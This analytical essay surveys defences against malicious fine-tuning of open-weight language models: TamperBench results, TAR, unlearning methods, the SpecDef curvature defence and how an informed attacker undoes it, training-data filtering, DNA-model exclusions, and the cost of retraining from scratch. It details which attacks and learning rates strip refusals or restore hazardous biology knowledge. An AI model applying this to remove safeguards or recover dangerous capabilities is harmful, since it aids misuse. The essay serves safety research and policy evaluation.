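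The researchers tampered with the models in nine ways, two of which were fine-tuning for harmless purposes. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. A separate program then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. The researchers counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost much of their ability. One model, whose general score fell from 59 to 18 percent, would have been little help to anyone.

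Every model failed under its most successful attack, with a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven to eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, but it also made the model much worse at the general test. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent, against about 45 percent for the original. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

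TamperBench measures refusals, so this doesn't test TAR's main claim. Qi and colleagues point out that TAR's developers had reported only marginal gains for refusals and had concentrated on blocking knowledge. Still, the loss of general ability fits a wider pattern. Casper and colleagues note that methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage a model's knowledge and fluency.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others removed most of the Llama models' general ability, and the attacks still largely worked.

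The defences did better against weak attacks. In one test, the researchers limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the data harmful. When they tuned a defence called Booster to resist this attack, one model's harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, models with tuned defences still scored at least 0.82. Booster may therefore help a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few harmful examples, but it would do very little to stop someone who wanted a harmful model.

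Larger models were no harder to tamper with. In a smaller set of experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version under the same type of attack. These were ordinary refusal-trained models, so the result doesn't show whether a purpose-built defence would work better at that size.

### Nine defences against one attacker

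TamperBench does not settle how well unlearning protects dangerous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues studied this question by comparing nine post-training defences, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop. They used eight-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family. They fine-tuned each model for up to 510 steps at five learning rates, three times at each, and recorded how many steps each model needed to score 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. The table gives averages for the undefended model and seven of the defences.

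| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to 60%, slowest learning rate | Steps to 60%, fastest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48% | 93 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 26% | not within 510 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not within 510 | 33 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 28% | not within 510 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM (unlearning) | 28% | not within 510 | 63 |
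| TAR | 29% | not within 510 | 66 |

At the slowest rate, most of the defences look excellent. The TAR model had recovered only to 31 percent when the run ended. A researcher who tested only that setting could honestly have reported a success, but an attacker can choose another, and at the fastest rate every one of these defences failed within 70 steps. A model trained on filtered data, also included in the comparison, held out longer than any of them.

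These figures may understate how much data and how many training steps it takes to get an assistant that gives reliable practical advice. Rosati and colleagues split WMDP-Bio into 1,020 questions for the attack and 255 for the test. The attacker therefore trained on correct answers to questions very similar to those in the test, and could have learned something about how the questions work as well as about biology. Someone who wants help with a laboratory protocol has no such ready-made dataset.

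The 60 percent target has the opposite effect. The undefended model scored only 48 percent, so the attacker had to raise each protected model well above that level. Just restoring the lost ability would presumably have taken fewer steps.

For both reasons, the comparison with the undefended model is more informative than the raw number of steps. At the fastest rate, the undefended model needed 10 steps and TAR needed 66. At six questions per step, the extra 56 steps amount to about 340 questions, or a third of one pass through the training set. TAR increased the number of steps more than sixfold, but the undefended model needed so few that this made almost no difference to the attacker's total work.

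In the original TAR configurations that Qi and colleagues list, the attacker trained on biology texts, which resemble the exam questions less closely than the data used here. TAR could therefore withstand 1,000 steps of training on those texts and still fail after 66 steps on the closer data. But a defence that depends on the attacker choosing less suitable data offers little protection.

The comparison also includes a more recent method, NPO-SAM, which improved only slightly on plain NPO. According to the survey of unlearning, NPO leaves a model in a fragile state where a small change to the weights brings the knowledge back. NPO-SAM is meant to fix this by training the model so that even the worst small change doesn't restore the knowledge. It lasted 63 steps at the fastest rate, against 46 for plain NPO, and 43 against 40 at the next fastest. The survey's explanation of NPO's weakness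 may well be correct despite the small gain.

### What the newest defences claim

*A Few Steps Further* examined fifteen defences and grouped them by what they try to deny the attacker. Some try to keep the model from becoming harmful. Others let it become harmful but try to make it lose its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker gets a model that complies but is useless. All fifteen prepare the model for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly, but nothing enforces those limits after release.

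Its experiments extended the attack to 3,375 steps. On one Llama model, at the highest learning rate, six defended versions finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, against 0.528 with no defence. The one clear exception was a defence called VAA, which kept the score of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, although the protected model started with much less general ability than the original (0.425 against 0.664). VAA did worse on other models, and each experiment ran only once, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this result.

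Developers can respond by training the model against longer simulated attacks. TAR's simulations take a lot of computation because the program runs a new attack for every adjustment it makes to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates an attack of several hundred steps, records how far the attack moved the weights, and reuses that record for many adjustments. In its fastest form, PATCHER takes about 55 percent longer than ordinary refusal training.

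In the reported tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model protected with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18 percent of the questions in one test set after 2,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning. With ordinary refusal training, the figure was 56 percent. PATCHER also cut the rate by more than half on two other test sets.

However, only a fifth of the attacker's examples were harmful, and they came from the same collection that the developers had used to simulate attacks. When the attacker used a different collection, the share of harmful answers on the first test set rose to 71 percent, close to the 76 percent for ordinary refusal training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. PATCHER protects the model's refusals and does not remove any dangerous knowledge the model has.

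Other researchers have recently tried to make unlearning last. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a method on WMDP-Bio and reports that, after an attack with 60 examples, the protected model answered 36 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for a model with plain NPO. The difference is large, but an attack with 60 examples is very small, and the attacker in Rosati and colleagues' comparison had 17 times as many.

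*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further training stage after unlearning. It reports that, in a three-billion-parameter model, less of the unlearned knowledge returned under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, while the model became better at learning new tasks. If this holds up, it would remove a common drawback of such safeguards, which is that they also make models harder for honest users to fine-tune. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also reports that its own method led to lower scores on cybersecurity questions after attack.

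All of these results come from the methods' own developers, as TAR's did in 2024. They may hold up better than TAR's, particularly as researchers now know about the mistakes that Qi and colleagues found. But the record so far is a reason to wait until other researchers have attacked the methods before relying on the reported figures.

Resistance to fine-tuning is also not enough by itself. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle under tampering that involves no training and takes fewer resources.

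### Why slowing down fine-tuning cannot stop an informed attacker

The failures described so far don't rule out a better method, but Rosati and colleagues prove that there is a limit to one whole approach, defences that only slow further training and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Fine-tuning reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. The process is a little like walking downhill in fog. The training program measures the slope at its current point, takes a step down and measures again. The safe step size depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Long steps are fine on a gentle hillside, but in a narrow ravine a long step lands high on the opposite wall, and the next one may land higher still.

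High curvature therefore forces small steps, and small steps mean more of them. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best possible method that uses only slopes, the number of steps needed is roughly

k ≈ D × √(2L / ε)

where D is the distance between the starting weights and the ones the attacker wants, L is the maximum curvature and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. If L rises a hundredfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many steps.

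A defender can raise L without changing the model's outputs. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, which both equal 1. The defender changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, so the product is still 1. But a small change to b now has a thousand times the effect it had before, and the curvature in that direction, which depends on the square of a, is a million times higher. Training normally uses one learning rate for all the weights, so the attacker has to make it small enough for b, and the rest of the model then hardly changes.

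Rosati and colleagues used this principle to build a defence called SpecDef. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. Scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point. At strong enough settings, SpecDef defeated ordinary fine-tuning and three more sophisticated training methods that take account of curvature.

An informed attacker can still undo this safeguard by spreading the exaggerated scaling across a larger model so that no single part is extreme. If the defender uses a multiplier M, making the protected part k times as deep reduces the multiplier to the k-th root of M. A multiplier of one million falls to 1,000 when k is 2 and to 100 when k is 3. The attacker's work grows in proportion to k, while the defender has to raise M enormously to make the attacker increase k by one.

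In a test on a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about four times as large, and undoing one of ten million required a model about ten times as large. Making the multiplier a hundred times larger therefore meant the attacker's model had to be only two and a half times larger. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes in the most demanding case, and each training step took nearly three times as long. For a very large model, a similar increase could put the attack out of reach for someone with a single computer, but not for anyone with a large budget.

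The proof assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not greatly amplify what passes through them. Rosati and colleagues argue that standard language models meet these conditions, or come close enough. Under these conditions, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, so the result applies to any defence that relies on doing so, including future ones. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows what the defender did, which seems right for a published model with a published method.

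The theorem does not cover every post-training defence. Unlearning and circuit breaking change what the model does, not only how fast it can be trained, and the evidence against them comes from experiments. The theorem also does not rule out protecting models with special hardware or encryption, which Rosati and colleagues suggest for future work.

They think slowing fine-tuning is still worthwhile for preventing accidents, the aim in their safety regime. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may weaken its refusals without noticing. TamperBench suggests that such accidents could be common, since the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. A defence that made them less likely would be useful even if an expert could remove it. SpecDef is a crude tool for this, however, because it blocks all fine-tuning, including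 fine-tuning for customer service.

In the security regime, Rosati and colleagues expect even a substantial training cost to deter only attackers with little skill or money. They say it would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

The theorem also does not cover knowledge that a model never had. It shows that an attacker can remove the extra curvature, L, and so fine-tune the model as quickly as if the defender had done nothing. Removing the curvature does not reduce D, the distance to the weights the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues set D aside as a means of defence because a pretrained model usually starts close to the weights a fine-tuner wants. That assumption is reasonable for a model that was trained on thousands of virology papers and then trained not to discuss them. A model that was never trained on such papers may start much further away, and the attacker would have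 to supply them.

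## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data hold up better?

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than adding safeguards after training, at least for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model. How much better depends on the attack. Filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, but one of them reached a high test score after about 126 steps of a different attack.

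### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to keep a language model from learning the biology that WMDP-Bio tests. They started with about 24,000 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected on the subjects of its questions. A language model went through some 15,000 of them and listed scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text, then checked each term again for relevance to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

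A program then searched every training document for these terms. Any document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. This word search cleared about 92 percent of some 410 million web documents.

The "strong" filter removes every flagged document. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 percent from a shorter final stage, which used more scientific text. The "weak" filter works the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage it passes the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Documents classified as harmless are kept, so the weak filter removed only 5 percent of that stage.

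The keyword list is crude without the classifier. In tests on labelled documents, it flagged 98 percent of the documents on risky subjects, but 42 to 56 percent of all the documents it flagged were harmless. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the strong filter must also remove a lot of text that a medical researcher would want a model to learn from.

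Filtering takes little computing compared with training. The most compute-intensive version, which used the classifier in both stages, added 0.83 percent to the computing needed to train the model. About half of that went on generating synthetic documents, which need not take more computing when the final model is larger, so the percentage could well be lower for larger models. But Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

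### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model had the same amount of training. The table shows how the models scored before any attack. Guessing would score about 25 percent on each of the four tests.

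| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, without easily guessed questions | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The first column overstates what the filtered models know, because always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 percent. The second column leaves out the 405 of 1,273 questions that three larger language models answered correctly from the options alone. For the third, the researchers hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

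The filters did little damage to general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on the general knowledge test by 1.7 percentage points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. Averaged over four general tests, the strong-filter model scored half a point below the unfiltered model, and the weak-filter model scored nearly two points above it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,000 risk-related papers. Each attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They repeated the attack four times per model, using two kinds of fine-tuning. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful content. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length,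 more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards did.

The reason the two kinds of safeguard differ is clearer when the fine-tuning text is harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the blocked biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change because those models had no suppressed biology knowledge to recover. A filtered model should therefore also be safer when a company fine-tunes it for an innocent purpose.

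One attack, which altered the filtered models' internal activations instead of their weights, did surprisingly well. It raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing.

The researchers also went beyond leaving material out and added documents with false biology to the final stage of training. This didn't make the models reliably harder to attack, and it often raised their scores on the biology test. The researchers guess that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

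O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's real obstacle may be the data rather than the 10,000 training steps, since extra steps cost little. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, so the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus a lot of expert time, on good training material.

That estimate may be too high. The $200,000 also paid for exam questions and work on other subjects, whereas the biology papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database. But those papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, which could be much harder to find or recognise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to what a model learns from it. If the data are easy to get, filtering adds about a day of computing to the attacker's work,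 which would deter only the least determined attackers.

The models are also weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, while an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024 scored 72 percent in their tests. They did not train the models to hold conversations, and they measured knowledge with exam questions, so the results don't show how a filtered assistant would perform in a laboratory project.

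### A faster attack on the same model

Rosati and colleagues compared the strong-filter model with nine post-training defences. At the fastest learning rate, the filtered model took about 126 steps to pass the target of 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. TAR, the best of the nine defences at that rate, took 66. The filter's advantage was therefore about twofold, far less than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found.

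The two attacks differed in several ways.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Biology papers | WMDP-Bio questions with their answers |
| Material per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Learning rate | One, between the two used by Rosati and colleagues | Two, one three times as high as the other |
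| Result | Resisted throughout | Passed 60% after about 126 steps at the higher rate; reached 47.6% after 510 steps at the lower rate |

The choice of material probably matters most. In 126 steps, the attacker went through about 750 exam questions. These can't contain much virology, but a model can learn from them how this particular exam works. If the strong-filter model learned no biology but learned to answer all 405 easily guessed questions, its score would rise from 40 percent to about 55 percent, based on O'Brien and colleagues' figures. That could account for most of the increase to 62 percent, but not all of it.

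Fine-tuning on general exam questions didn't have the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, and its score on the harder-to-guess part of WMDP-Bio rose by only two points. The attacker seems to have needed questions from the test itself, and a model that has learned the quirks of one test may still give useless advice.

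The 126-step result should not be dismissed entirely, because the same model lasted 510 steps when the learning rate was a third as high. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate when they trained the model on papers. They tried to make this attack as strong as possible, but they warn that other kinds of tampering might bring out more. A higher rate might also have worked faster with the papers, so the 10,000-step result is evidence only that one attack failed.

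The scores are also hard to compare across the two papers. An undefended eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 48 percent in Rosati and colleagues' tests, while the instruction-tuned version scored 72 percent in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. I would most trust a comparison in which the models were trained on biology papers at several learning rates and then tested on a practical task, but nobody has reported one.

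### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents wastes harmless text when only part of a document is on the blocked subject. For example, an article on growing vegetables without soil may mention salmonella in one sentence. To keep that small amount of microbiology out of the training data, the filter must also remove all the article's information about farming.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier that labels each token instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to leave biology, a neighbouring subject, unaffected. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained one group of models on data with the medical documents removed. For a second group, they kept the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the models to predict them. For a third,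 they replaced every medical token with a blank marker.

About 77 percent of the documents contained some medical tokens, but the document filter marked only 18 percent as medical, so it left medical text in many of the others. About half the tokens in the documents it marked were not medical, so it also discarded a lot of harmless text.

Token filtering did better on both counts. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced the models' ability in biology less. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology and did not lower it in subjects further from medicine. On ordinary health questions, models with token filtering gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

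Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model with blank markers. To calculate it, they trained a series of unfiltered models with increasing amounts of computing and recorded how well each predicted medical text. They estimated that an unfiltered model would be as bad at medicine as the filtered one if it were trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th.

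The 7,000-fold figure therefore measures how little medicine the model picked up from the filtered data. It doesn't mean an attacker must spend 7,000 times as much. An attacker would fine-tune the model directly on medical papers, and a model learns medicine far faster from those than from the few traces a filter misses.

The 7,000-fold figure is also rough. When models are trained as efficiently as possible, the computing they need grows approximately with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model would have used about 900 times as much as the smallest. The estimate is outside that range, so it probably depends on extending the trend to models with fewer than 61 million parameters.

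### Does the protection grow with the model?

Rathi and Radford provide some of the measurements by model size that *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* called for. They fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They chose the learning rate that reached that level in the fewest steps, which is a harder test than using a fixed rate. They did the same to models protected with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes dangerous activations towards noise.

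At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens in a model trained with blank markers in place of medical tokens as in a model treated with RMU. It took three times as many if the model had read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used.

That last result is much less impressive than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differed in subject, models, unlearning method and goal. Rathi and Radford's attacker had to recover everything the filter had removed, while O'Brien and colleagues looked at test scores. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of document filtering depends a good deal on the subject and on how recovery is measured.

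As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering or RMU became a smaller share of pretraining compute. The share fell faster for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage widened.

The share matters because it is roughly the removal cost R divided by the retraining cost T, counting only computing. If it falls as models grow, an attacker saves a larger proportion of the work by starting from the released model, and the protection from filtering drops further below the limit that retraining sets.

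A larger filtered model may still take more computing to attack than a smaller one, even if restoring the blocked ability takes a smaller share of the computing used to pretrain it. To use invented figures, suppose pretraining the larger model takes 100 times as much computing. If the share needed for the attack falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the attacker of the larger model still needs ten times as much computing. If it falls to 0.005 percent, the attacker needs half as much. Rathi and Radford give their results as shares, which show how the relative amount of computing changes but not the absolute amount.

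Their largest model is also about a thousandth the size of the largest open-weight models. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that filtering misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, similarly learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

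A developer who relies on filtering also has to filter thoroughly and from the start of training. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40 percent of the way through training, the effect on what the model learned was about ten times weaker. Even a small rise in the number of mislabelled tokens made a good filter noticeably worse. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some ability in every subject.

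### Supplying the missing text

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a user can paste in what was left out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions they made from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included.

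Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely closed this gap. The two methods also worked better together against some other attacks. But none of the tested models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Casper and colleagues say tamper-resistant protection against supplied text remains unsolved.

How much this matters depends on what the user needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, the user could find it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, but less so for a long project, where the user may not know which papers to look for or how to reconcile two that disagree. A model that can search, read and combine fifty papers could be a great help to that user, even if the dangerous material was left out of its training data.

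A filtered model's lack of knowledge might still limit it, even when it has search tools. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at searching for answers in their own field, and suggest that the same may be true of language models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until somebody compares a filtered and an unfiltered model on a realistic task, both with search tools, it will be hard to say how much of the benefit of filtering remains outside exams.

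Supplying text to a filtered model can also help legitimate users. A vaccine researcher can give the model papers that were left out of its training data and recover part of what filtering removed, without fine-tuning it.

### What a filter can and cannot remove

Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It does not seem to do this for simple tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, or for some narrower scientific topics.

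O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference to how a model acquires each kind of ability. Detailed facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, and a model that hasn't seen those documents can't easily work out the facts. A rude tone needs no special facts, so a model can learn it from many ordinary texts or from a handful of examples in a prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this explanation on two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained, one of them on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model's variants were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model's. They were also much easier to sway with a few examples of compliance in the prompt. The models were small, and the researchers caution that larger ones may behave differently.

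Some researchers conclude from results like these that a model has to see bad material to learn to avoid it. If that were true of dangerous knowledge, filtering would undermine refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that the effect on refusal training depends on the filter. They trained their filtered models to decline medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained on data with blank markers declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on document-filtered data declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

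Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. Someone who wants to fix a vulnerability has to find it first, just as an attacker does, and both rely on a general understanding of code. A filter broad enough to remove the ability to find vulnerabilities would probably make the model a poor programmer, and few developers would release such a model or find users for it.

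Even in biology, filtering may harm honest users more than benchmark scores reflect. General tests contain few questions that only a virologist could answer, so a model can lose most of its knowledge of virology while its score barely falls. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, though they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem. A laboratory that needs the missing knowledge could restore it by fine-tuning the model.

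Developers' own filters are hard to judge, partly because the leading companies that mention filtering don't explain precisely how they checked the results, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Casper and colleagues cite a study of gpt-oss in which filtering proved ineffective, and take this as a sign that success may depend on how a developer filters the data.

### Models trained on DNA

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that learn from genetic sequences instead of prose. Evo 2 is an open-weight model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learned to predict DNA from the genomes of a vast range of organisms. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, so that the model would be poor at working with those viruses.

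*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion of dangerous data from training. After fine-tuning on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, Evo 2 became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also did better than chance, though only modestly, on a task relevant to misuse. Fine-tuning therefore restored some of the ability that the developers had tried to keep out, but this is far from showing that the model could help someone design a working virus.

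Attackers are less likely to struggle to find training data for biological sequence models than for language models. Public databases already hold the genomes of many human viruses in a standard format, so an attacker has less need for an expert to choose the data. Judging whether the retrained model's output would work in a living cell still takes laboratory skill, and leaving sequences out of the original training data does not change how hard that is.

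## What does training from scratch cost, and how fast is it falling?

In 2026, training a language model from scratch costs from about $43,000 for a small research model to hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model. The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling, probably by a factor of several each year. Since nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than to replace the model, this decline limits how long even a perfect safeguard stays valuable.

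### How to price a training run

The computing cost of a run depends on how many operations it needs, how fast the chips are, how much of that speed they achieve in practice, and what they cost to rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, combine these as

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

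where speed is in operations per second and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, that comes to 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The real figure was higher, 3.1 × 10²², mainly because the researchers recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, to save memory. One complete run took 15,632 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 56 percent of peak speed, or about five days on 128 chips.

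EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $43,000 at the transaction price and $55,000 at the advertised price.

O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, about eleven times the price of one run. Much of the difference went on other models they trained for comparison, and they may also have paid more per hour. Someone who copied their published recipe would need only one run, if it worked the first time.

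### From a small model to the frontier

The final training run for a strong open-weight model costs millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, training R1 would have cost roughly $5 million to $22 million.

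A model's final training run can be a small part of its developer's spending on research computing. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, disclosed this spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for only 22.6 percent of MiniMax's spending (about $32 million) and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's (about $27 million). The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

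The same analysis estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final training runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

These costs don't include salaries. In an earlier study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the development cost, leaving between a third and a half for staff and everything else.

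| Model | Final run | Computing for wider development | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model, as trained by O'Brien and colleagues | About $43,000 | $476,000 for the whole project's pretraining | A university group, a small firm, or a person with savings |
| Strong open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 | About $5 million to $22 million | $141 million to $216 million a year at MiniMax and Z.ai | A well-funded company, a government, or a very rich person |
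| Frontier model | Hundreds of millions | Billions of dollars a year | A few companies and governments |

An attacker who wants to replace a model would rarely have to pay everything in the third column. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works and skip much of the experimentation. If so, such companies should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to confirm the pattern or rule it out. The retraining cost T is therefore probably close to the price of the final run when the developer has published its data and code, and well above it when the training recipe is secret.

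Even someone with enough money may not be able to rent the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that all types of chips were sold out for on-demand rental in early 2026. A person with $43,000 might have struggled to find 128 of them for a week.

The price of using a model has also fallen quickly, but it is separate from these training figures. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research computing and about $2.7 billion for running models for customers. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but a company-wide total is a poor guide to the cost of any one model. Cheaper use helps an attacker who already has a suitable model, but it doesn't provide the model.

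### How far the tests are from the ceiling

The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models took 34 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one type of H200 at $3.62 an hour, which makes the attack cost about $123. Training the model cost about 350 times as much.

The attack used 305 million tokens, or 0.055 percent of the number used in the original training. It took a larger share of the chip-hours, 0.22 percent, because it processed only about a quarter as many tokens per chip-hour as the original training did.

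The attack failed, so for this method the removal cost R is more than $123, but it could be $150 or $40,000. The test covered only the lowest 0.3 percent of the range between zero and the cost of a new model, so the safeguard could be much better than anyone has shown. It could also be worse, since Rosati and colleagues restored a high exam score with far fewer steps, although they trained on questions from the exam itself.

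The ceiling is low in any case. If somebody built a safeguard for this model that no amount of fine-tuning could remove, it would hold up an attacker only until they found $43,000, which is about the price of a new car. (In this case the attacker wouldn't need even that, because O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered version too.)

For a model this small, the cost of training from scratch might already limit how much protection today's filters give. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on ready-made collections of web pages and scientific text, although they raised the share of scientific text in the final stage with WMDP-Bio scores in mind. If assembling good material for an attack cost $50,000, in line with their guess of tens of thousands, training a new model on unfiltered data would be cheaper. But the new model would be only as good at biology as their unfiltered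 model, which is rather weak.

### Why removal usually costs much less

Someone who trains a replacement from scratch has to pay to teach it everything the original model learned, including grammar, arithmetic, programming and history. They would only have to add what the model is missing if they started from the released weights.

If the documents that the strong filter removed were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, and training on all of them would cost about $3,600 at October prices. That is less than a tenth of the cost of a new model. An attacker should need much less data, because the filter also removes a lot of harmless biology. Refusal training leaves even less to restore, since the knowledge never left the model.

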